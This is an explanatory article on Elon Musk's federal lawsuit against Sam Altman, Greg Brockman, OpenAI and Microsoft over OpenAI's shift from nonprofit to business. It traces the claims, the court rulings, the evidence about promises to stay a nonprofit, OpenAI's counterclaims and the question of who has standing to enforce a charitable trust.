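# Musk v. Altman: the federal lawsuit over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business (2024–2026)

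## The parties, the claims and the refusal of an injunction

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over the change of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from a nonprofit laboratory into a business. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of its largest early donors, sued the company and two other co-founders, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, in August 2024. He accused them of taking his donations for a charity and using them to enrich themselves. They denied it and called the suit baseless harassment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in federal court in Oakland, California. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The deadline, set by the statute of limitations, runs from when the claimant discovered the wrong or should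 have discovered it.

### OpenAI and its early donor

The parties agree on most of the early history, which Gonzalez Rogers set out in a January 2026 ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Musk and Altman became co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he paid until September 2020. Earlier figures were higher. Musk claimed more than $44 million in his complaint, a figure the judge called undisputed in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer told her $45 million.

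By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the research, and they fell out over what to do. Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns and owed the excess to the nonprofit. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI's own witness put the cap "north of $250 billion". Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

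Musk started xAI, a rival to OpenAI, in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter. OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025, during the lawsuit.

### The complaints of 2024

Musk first sued in a California state court in San Francisco, where he filed a complaint for breach of contract in February 2024 and withdrew it in June. He began the federal case, a separate suit, on 5 August 2024, and accounts that date it from February confuse the two suits. The first suit had rested on a supposed "Founding Agreement" between Musk and OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyers asked the federal court to dismiss the new complaint that October, they called it the "carcass" of that agreement, now "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

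In August Musk was the only plaintiff, and the defendants were Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies. On 14 November 2024 he filed an amended complaint of 107 pages and 26 claims. A footnote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the parties it added. The new plaintiffs were xAI and Shivon Zilis, an employee of Musk's who had sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023. The new defendants were Microsoft, Reid Hoffman (an investor who had been a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI), the Microsoft executive Deannah Templeton, and Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California. Musk made no accusation against Bonta, but named him as a defendant to make him a party to the case after trying to bring him in as a fellow plaintiff and receiving no answer.

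The complaint still centred on Musk's donations. He claimed that they had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use gifts for their stated charitable purpose. He also claimed breach of contract, fraud and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit gained at someone else's expense when fairness requires returning it. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting, or knowingly giving substantial help to another's breach of duty. Two broader theories in the complaint were based on organised crime law and competition law.

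### The racketeering theory

Congress passed RICO, the federal racketeering statute, in 1970 to fight organised crime, but the law also lets private parties sue. Under its main provision, a plaintiff must show that the defendants conducted an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering, meaning a series of crimes from a statutory list (the "predicate acts"), and that this injured the plaintiff's business or property. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI was the enterprise and that Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries had run it corruptly by exploiting Musk's donations, using the money to develop valuable technology, and creating the subsidiaries to profit from it.

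*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed these claims on 1 May 2025. Musk and xAI had also relied on two further provisions, which cover investing the proceeds of racketeering and using it to gain control of an enterprise. Both require an injury distinct from the harm done by the crimes themselves. The plaintiffs attributed Musk's loss of $44 million to the alleged crimes, and xAI's injury to the investment and control that followed. Because the complaint did not treat Musk and xAI as the same party, neither could rely on the other's injury. The judge also quoted OpenAI's lawyers, who said that misuse of Musk's gifts from 2018 could hardly have caused competitive harm to a company launched in 2023. The claim under the main provision failed because developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not among the listed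 crimes, and the other allegations had no clear connection to how OpenAI was run.

She allowed the plaintiffs to try again on the main provision, and Musk filed a second amended complaint on 22 May. On 12 August 2025 she dismissed the racketeering claim again. She held, in a ruling quoted in MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025), that the messages to Musk from 2015 and 2017 did not show OpenAI operating as a fraudulent enterprise, and that the newly alleged misrepresentations lacked the necessary detail. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that this dismissal was with prejudice, so Musk could not plead racketeering a third time.

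### The antitrust theories

The competition claims were mostly xAI's. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), based them on OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion and included about $750 million from Microsoft. Newspapers had reported that OpenAI asked investors in that round not to fund its competitors. The lawyers said that what they called the "fund no competitors" edict singled out xAI and also affected other start-ups, including Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI.

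Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most such agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing market power, actual effects and any business justification. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without that inquiry, and a group boycott can be one of them. For a boycott to qualify, the plaintiff must prove a horizontal agreement, one between firms at the same level of the market. An understanding between OpenAI and an investor is not horizontal, because OpenAI seeks capital and the investor supplies it.

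Toberoff and Parkkinen made two arguments that the agreement was horizontal. The first was that OpenAI and Microsoft both compete with xAI, so if they jointly pressed investors not to fund it, the agreement between them was horizontal. The alternative was a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with OpenAI as the hub and the investors as spokes who had agreed with one another. They had no document proving that the investors had agreed, and inferred it from the investors' self-interest. An investor that shuns xAI gives up a chance to diversify, they argued, which makes sense only if the other investors shun xAI too. To show harm, they cited a major investor in the October round that had since declined to invest in xAI.

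Their next complaint was about shared directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, if both are above a modest size. The rule is preventive, so a plaintiff need not show that the companies colluded. Hoffman had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017 and on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton had attended OpenAI's board for Microsoft as a non-voting observer from November 2023 to July 2024. The lawyers argued that a corporation can itself break the rule by placing its agents on a competitor's board. They wanted an order to stop both companies from exploiting any confidential information that had passed between them.

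In both arguments, Musk's lawyers portrayed OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of the computing power on which OpenAI trained its models, and it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI technology and a large stake in the for-profit companies. The lawyers alleged that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft used this position to force his return and the departure of the directors who had removed him, and obtained the observer's seat in the process. They put the two companies' combined share of the generative AI market at nearly 70 per cent. These facts are most directly relevant to the suit's claims of monopolisation, exclusive dealing and unlawful acquisition, but the lawyers left those claims out of the motion. They confined it to conduct that they thought the public record alone proved illegal.

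In January 2025, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, gave the court their view of the law in an amicus brief, a filing by a non-party to inform the court. They took no side on the facts, but argued that a director's resignation does not by itself end a claim over shared boards, which mattered because Hoffman and Templeton had both left.

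### The motion for an injunction

OpenAI was by then planning to convert more fully into a for-profit business, and a trial was years away. On 29 November 2024 Musk, Zilis and xAI therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that bars a party from taking certain actions until the court has decided the case. They asked the court to prohibit four things: agreements with investors not to fund competitors; shared directors and the use of information gained through them; the conversion of OpenAI or the transfer of its important assets; and business between OpenAI and any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

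The hearing on the injunction took place on 4 February 2025 and lasted three hours. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers found the filings vague and expected to refuse the injunction, though she added that "something is going to trial in this case." *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that she called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", and the judge said that it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

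She issued her order on 4 March. To get an injunction, a plaintiff must usually show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of fairness between the parties favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The federal appeals court for the western states also allows a plaintiff to show only serious questions about the merits, rather than likely success, if the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favour and it still meets the requirements of harm and public interest.

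The plaintiffs had almost no evidence of the alleged investor edict. Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because any injury was xAI's. xAI submitted three news articles, which the judge discounted as hearsay, and admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. The only evidence of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Altman swore that OpenAI had set no such condition for investing, but said that certain investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose it if they took an active stake in a competitor. The judge did not decide whether this was true, but noted that the plaintiffs had failed to rebut the possible business reasons for such a rule. She also saw no irreparable harm to xAI, which had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

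The claim about shared directors failed on timing. The plaintiffs relied on two older cases in which a director's resignation did not end the claim, even though in one of them the director had resigned before the complaint was filed. Gonzalez Rogers read later Supreme Court decisions as limiting that principle to suits in which the plaintiff had standing at the outset. The claim was first raised in November 2024, four months after Templeton left and well over a year after Hoffman did, so there was "no claim to moot". She dismissed it altogether. Her order does not mention the agencies' brief.

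She rejected the self-dealing request in the same way. California allows only certain people to sue over a charity's dealings with its own directors, mainly the Attorney General and the charity's current directors, officers and members. Musk and Zilis were former members, so they did not qualify.

To support his charitable trust claim, Musk had undisputed donations and a series of emails from the founders, and the judge accepted for the time being that he could sue as the settlor, the person whose gift creates a trust. But there was no contract or deed of gift, and some evidence suggested that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and the likelihood of success "a toss-up".

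The rest of the test depended on whether a trust existed. If it did, she wrote, the public interest and the balance of fairness would both favour an injunction, and spending the public's money on a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would be a significant and irreparable harm. By public money she meant the tax deductions that donors to a charity receive. But Musk's case on harm and fairness assumed the trust whose existence was in doubt, and she would not halt a company's reorganisation on that basis, even though she had earlier described a looser version of the test that required only a serious question, and a toss-up might count as one. Six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer had also offered OpenAI's board $97.4 billion for all its assets on behalf of a group of buyers, which she remarked undermined the claim of irreparable harm.

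The judge refused all four requests but offered an early trial, in the autumn of 2025, on the charitable trust claim and perhaps the related contract claims. The other claims would wait, because the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. OpenAI and Toberoff both welcomed the ruling, and Toberoff told Law360 that his side would accept the offer (*Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, 2025). Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence. That is a fair reading of "toss-up", and the charitable trust claim was the only one of the four grounds on which Musk's side had come near to meeting the test.

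### From 26 claims to three

On 4 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases. Phase one covered the claims about the charity, with a trial in the spring of 2026. Phase two covered the antitrust claims, which she put on hold, and later OpenAI's counterclaims, in which it accused Musk of harassment and a sham bid for its assets. She chose the claims for phase one by adopting OpenAI's proposal over Musk's.

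Her order of 1 May 2025 then dismissed a good part of the phase one claims. She found that the emails did not form an express contract, though Musk could still argue that the parties' conduct implied one. The state claim of false advertising failed because Musk had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. The claim that Microsoft had assisted a fraud again failed on timing, because the alleged false promises ended in early 2019 and Microsoft's involvement began that July. The order also removed OpenAI's subsidiaries, because Musk had described them as mere extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent cannot conspire with its own principal.

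In October 2025 the court made Musk choose between his claims for implied contract and unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment. Because he was no longer asserting a contract, he also lost his claim that Microsoft had interfered with it. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court gives only when no material fact is in real dispute. In January 2026 the judge denied OpenAI's request on every remaining claim but granted Microsoft's on two of the three claims against it.

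| Claim | Defendants | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Trial |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft | Trial; summary judgment for Microsoft, January 2026 |
| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft, OpenAI's subsidiaries | Trial against Microsoft; dismissal for the subsidiaries, May 2025 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Withdrawal by Musk, April 2026 |
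| Implied contract | Altman, OpenAI | Withdrawal by Musk, October 2025 |
| Interference with contract | Microsoft, OpenAI's subsidiaries | Dismissal for the subsidiaries, May 2025; summary judgment for Microsoft, January 2026 |
| Express contract; aiding and abetting fraud; false advertising under state law | Various | Dismissal, May 2025 |
| Racketeering | Altman, Brockman, Microsoft, OpenAI's subsidiaries | Final dismissal, August 2025 |
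| Shared directors; self-dealing | Various | Dismissal, March 2025 |
| Other antitrust claims; unfair competition; false advertising under federal law | Various | Phase two |

On 24 April 2026, the Friday before jury selection, the judge granted Musk's request to "streamline" the case by dropping his fraud claims, the last claims to be cut. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, counted two claims left of the original 26, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. That count omits the claim against Microsoft for aiding and abetting, which had survived in January and also went to trial. Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had meant to deceive him.

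Musk's demands had meanwhile grown. He sought as much as $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. OpenAI's lawyers called these demands a "legal ambush". The judge planned to hear the case in two parts, liability first and then remedies. She used an advisory jury on liability and was free to adopt or reject its verdict.

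## Did OpenAI promise Musk that it would stay a nonprofit?

In May 2026 the jury decided only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, not whether OpenAI had promised him it would stay a nonprofit (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). No contract or deed set out the terms of Musk's donations, so both sides argued from what the founders wrote to one another between 2015 and 2018, and from Brockman's private notes, which he had to hand over during the lawsuit.

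### Musk's evidence

The founders set OpenAI up on the principles that its technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source" the technology (release it for anyone to use), and that it was not "organized for the private gain of any person". They also agreed that the foundation would own what it developed and use it "for the good of the world". Musk testified that he gave his money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

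On 20 September 2017, as the founders argued over a possible for-profit company, Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give nothing more "until you have made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis, then Musk's liaison with OpenAI, reported that Brockman also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman again told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, since its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Musk left the board that February but agreed to keep donating, and he paid almost $10 million more towards the rent. Gonzalez Rogers described these exchanges in her summary judgment ruling of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published.

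She also quoted Brockman's notes, which are the most damaging documents in the case. In September 2017 he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that if they did convert, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". After a meeting with Musk, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

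Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo then questioned him about the "$1B" note and asked why he had not given most of his gains to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Brockman also told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

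### OpenAI's account of the same months

OpenAI answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, provided that he ran it. In its April 2025 counterclaims, its lawyers quoted him as saying at the founding that a nonprofit was not "optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better (OpenAI, 2025). By mid-2017 he thought that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". OpenAI's work on the video game Dota had shown that more computing power kept producing better results, and the founders expected to need billions of dollars a year. At the launch Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments and promised to cover whatever others did not give, but OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020.

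According to OpenAI, the talks broke down over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control most of the board seats, at least at first. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the shares because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation for the new business on 15 September 2017, five days before Musk's ultimatum. Sutskever objected that the plan would create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he called "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The others refused that too.

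Given this history, Musk's ultimatum looks more like the reaction of someone who had lost a negotiation than a donor's defence of a principle. But he still made further funding depend on a commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman replied encouragingly.

On 16 January 2026, the day after the ruling, OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk's lawyers had quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor", and the judge had repeated the phrase. The longer extracts show that Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company. He said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". That arrangement is close to OpenAI's structure today, and the context badly weakens Musk's use of the phrase.

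OpenAI also gave its own explanation of the word "lie". It said that in early October 2017 Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk meant by a commitment: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. They never accepted. By OpenAI's account, Brockman was explaining to himself that he could not accept because agreeing and then converting would have been a lie. The next line of the notes supports this reading, because Brockman drafted what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". Elsewhere he wrote that a public benefit corporation would have been their first choice, but that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

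OpenAI's reading of the sentence about lying is the more natural one, though it explains less well why Brockman thought Musk could "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew of the preference for a public benefit corporation, but it also admits that the others privately considered removing him from the board that November.

Musk's second term, that OpenAI be open source, has weaker support. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised open-source technology only "when applicable". In January 2016 Musk agreed with Sutskever's suggestion that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share science".

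OpenAI also argued that it had told Musk about the for-profit arm. Altman sent him the draft terms on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the news came out on 11 March, he asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". OpenAI says it also offered him shares and that he declined them. If Musk had believed that OpenAI had promised not to create any such company, one might have expected him to object.

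Musk replied that OpenAI had made the new company sound more modest than it was. Altman had written that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap on profits was or that nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved. Four months later Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in return for rights to as much as $20 billion in profits. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. What Musk knew by then later decided the case, but on whether he had sued in time rather than on whether OpenAI had made the promise.

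### General and specific gifts

Musk's gifts did not necessarily create a charitable trust, even if all the founders understood that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor who intends to create the trust. The judge relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, under which a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but is an ordinary donation if it is for the charity's general purposes.

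In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts were general and said it had found no written restriction on any of them. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to these and did not object. He had also given through intermediaries, which OpenAI said he had no power to bind. The conditions his lawyers named matched the public commitments in OpenAI's certificate and charter. OpenAI argued that every gift to a charity is subject to such commitments, so if they were enough to create a trust, almost any donor could claim to have created one. The closest thing to an earmarked gift was some Tesla cars for four named employees, who received them.

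Gonzalez Rogers disagreed about the law. She reasoned that a donor who gives money to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital already does research. Musk could likewise have donated on condition that OpenAI remain an open-source nonprofit. Whether he had done so was a question of fact. His testimony supported the claim, but there was no written condition. On a motion for summary judgment she had to read the evidence in his favour, so her ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably believe him.

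Her comparison is open to doubt. A hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research limits how it can spend the money. A condition that a nonprofit remain a nonprofit has no effect unless the organisation later changes. OpenAI could fairly say that this condition concerns what the charity is and doesn't name a particular use for the money. Musk could answer that OpenAI's nonprofit status was exactly what he cared about. His lawyers also argued that the rule on general gifts applies only to members of the public, not to a charity's founders, but the judge called that argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not decide it.

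In response to the fraud claims, OpenAI argued that the assurances of September 2017 were "expressions of present feeling", too vague to count as promises, and that Musk had not relied on them. Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he had stopped his large donations that August, a month before the assurances. The judge answered that California law treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a false statement of fact, and that Brockman's notes could suggest an intent to deceive. Musk's later rent payments were some evidence that he had relied on the assurances.

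Those claims would therefore have gone to the jury if Musk had not withdrawn them just before the trial. In a filing quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), his lawyers said they wanted to focus on the claims closest to his "overriding goal" of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. The withdrawal weakened his position, because whether a trust exists depends on the terms of each gift when Musk made it, and he had made most of his gifts before the September emails and Brockman's November notes. Those documents could show what the founders later thought they owed him, but they are weak evidence of the terms he set in 2016.

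### What Microsoft knew

To hold Microsoft liable for aiding and abetting, Musk had to prove that the company actually knew of the breach he alleged. A vague suspicion is not enough, though a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances. Microsoft asked for summary judgment on this point alone.

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He said he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the next month record a wish not "to get caught up in something"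 because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). According to the notes, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". In 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft his plans for a restructuring, one aim of which was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and no witness had testified otherwise. OpenAI disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption. In the 2019 and 2021 investment agreements, and again in 2023, OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deals would not breach any obligation to a third party. The judge held that this evidence contradicted Musk's but did not negate it, and she left the matter to the jury.

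Musk's evidence shows fairly clearly that Microsoft's executives expected donors to be unhappy. It is weaker evidence that they knew of a legal duty, because Scott was asking a question, and it was about a hardware venture, a year before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company.

Aiding and abetting was the only claim against Microsoft to survive the ruling. Musk's unjust enrichment claim failed because he had not directly given Microsoft any benefit. He also accepted that this claim relied on the same evidence as the aiding and abetting claim and sought the same relief.

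### The counterclaims and the $97.4 billion bid

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its counterclaims that Musk sued because he "could not tolerate seeing such success for an enterprise he had abandoned". He had left in 2018, predicting that OpenAI would fail. The lawyers pointed to his conduct in the spring of 2023. He incorporated xAI in March without announcing it, and days later supported a call for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4. A few weeks later, his lawyer demanded OpenAI's internal documents without mentioning xAI.

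OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI concerned his offer to buy the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI alleged unfair competition under California law and interference with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Musk's lawyer had sent the $97.4 billion offer on 10 February 2025, with xAI among the bidders, and OpenAI's board unanimously rejected it four days later.

OpenAI called the bid a sham for several reasons. The letter contained no evidence of financing. In it, the bidders based their price partly on financial projections that OpenAI had never given them, and none of them had examined the business. OpenAI alleged that the figure was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in an Iain Banks novel. One of the investors, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Musk's lawyer had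 also given the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. OpenAI said it had to pay for legal and financial analysis of the offer, and that the publicity threatened its fundraising.

Musk asked the court to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025), but Gonzalez Rogers refused on 12 August 2025. California's litigation privilege protects statements people make as part of a lawsuit, but she held that Musk's publicity for the bid was too far removed from courtroom advocacy to qualify, according to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). At that stage it was enough for OpenAI "to allege that the bid was a sham and designed to mislead", she wrote in a passage quoted in *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk after years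 of X trolling*, and OpenAI had also alleged harm to its business. She also criticised the "gamesmanship of both sides". The counterclaims were then left for phase two.

Musk's side gave two accounts of the bid. In February 2025 his lawyers said he would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. At the trial, Birchall testified that the bidders had feared Altman would undervalue the nonprofit in the restructuring because Altman was on both sides of the deal. The judge struck Birchall's first attempt to explain this because he had not shown how he knew it, and Birchall was then questioned about it again piece by piece, according to AIChief's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman happened while the jury was out of the room*. On 30 April 2026, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which made it possible to introduce damaging evidence about the bid. The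 judge paused the trial to question them, Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

Birchall's explanation is consistent with one of OpenAI's complaints, that the bid artificially raised the minimum value of the nonprofit's assets. A higher valuation would have helped the charity at the expense of the investors in the business, so the bid could have served the charity even if Musk never meant to buy anything. But the bid is hard to reconcile with the rest of Musk's case, because he was asking a court to keep these assets in a charity while offering to buy them for a group that included his own for-profit company.

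## Who may enforce OpenAI's charitable mission?

Even if OpenAI had promised Musk that it would stay a nonprofit, he did not necessarily have the right to enforce that promise. The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who misuses their money, but a charity serves the public at large, so American law has traditionally left the policing of charities to each state's attorney general. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI. It is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its headquarters are in California, whose attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there.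 The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI recites these powers.

In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued first that Musk had no standing to bring the charitable trust claim, because a donor who has given money away keeps no special interest in it that would entitle him to sue. Musk's view was that a donor who sets terms for a gift can enforce them.

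### The January 2026 ruling on standing

When Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025, she accepted that Musk could sue as the settlor. She confirmed this in her summary judgment ruling, which FindLaw published, and explained her reasons at length.

She began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1964. Until then, only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. *Holt* allowed others with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, to sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, mainly those brought by the general public. Justice Traynor added that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes also have an interest in the trust. The court did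 not need that remark to decide the case, so it is *dicta*, which later courts do not have to follow.

*L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 California appeals court decision, is closer to Musk's situation. A donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA to support basic research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another University of California medical school. The donor sued because UCLA had not appointed a qualified person, and the court rejected UCLA's argument that only the Attorney General could sue. OpenAI argued that the case was different because the donor stood to get its money back, but Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school. Musk's position is still weaker than the donor's, because the donor had a contract that spelled out its conditions and Musk had no such contract.

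Two editions of the *Restatement of Trusts* differ on whether a settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, may sue to enforce it. The second edition, from 1959, lists who may sue and expressly excludes settlors and their heirs, while the third, in a provision from 2012, expressly includes settlors. OpenAI argued that California courts had adopted the second edition's rule in *Holt* and had never adopted the third's. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California's appeals courts treat the third edition as an update of the second, and that OpenAI had found no case requiring them to adopt it "phrase-by-phrase".

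Her statement that OpenAI's argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law" is too strong. *Holt* relied on the edition that excluded settlors. One of the later decisions she quoted says only that courts "may look to the Restatement Third of Trusts for guidance", and none of the passages she quoted about the new edition concerns a donor. *L.B.* supports her conclusion much better.

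She also found that Musk had a special interest, partly because he had kept a right to give advice. She cited his agreements with the intermediaries that passed on his money. Those agreements let him advise the intermediaries on where to send it, which is different from a right to advise OpenAI on how to use it. Finally, OpenAI argued that California's statute on who may sue a charity does not apply to a Delaware corporation. She held that it does, because OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California, has its main office there and allegedly broke its duties there.

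OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his legal connection to his gifts before OpenAI received them, because he had donated through intermediaries. His first gifts went through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later ones went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should get the money. The organisation that runs the fund owns the money in the meantime and may ignore the recommendation.

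OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had sued over fees that Schwab took from his donor-advised fund, because they left less for him to direct to charity. He lost because he had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid the fees. Gonzalez Rogers found three differences between that case and Musk's. First, Musk was suing the charity that received his gifts for breaking their terms, rather than suing a fund over its fees. Second, he had used his right to advise, and the funds had followed his advice. Third, the trial judge in *Pinkert* had contrasted that case with *L.B.*, where the donor had restricted the gift. Gonzalez Rogers added that a ruling for OpenAI would weaken the enforcement of a great many charitable trusts.

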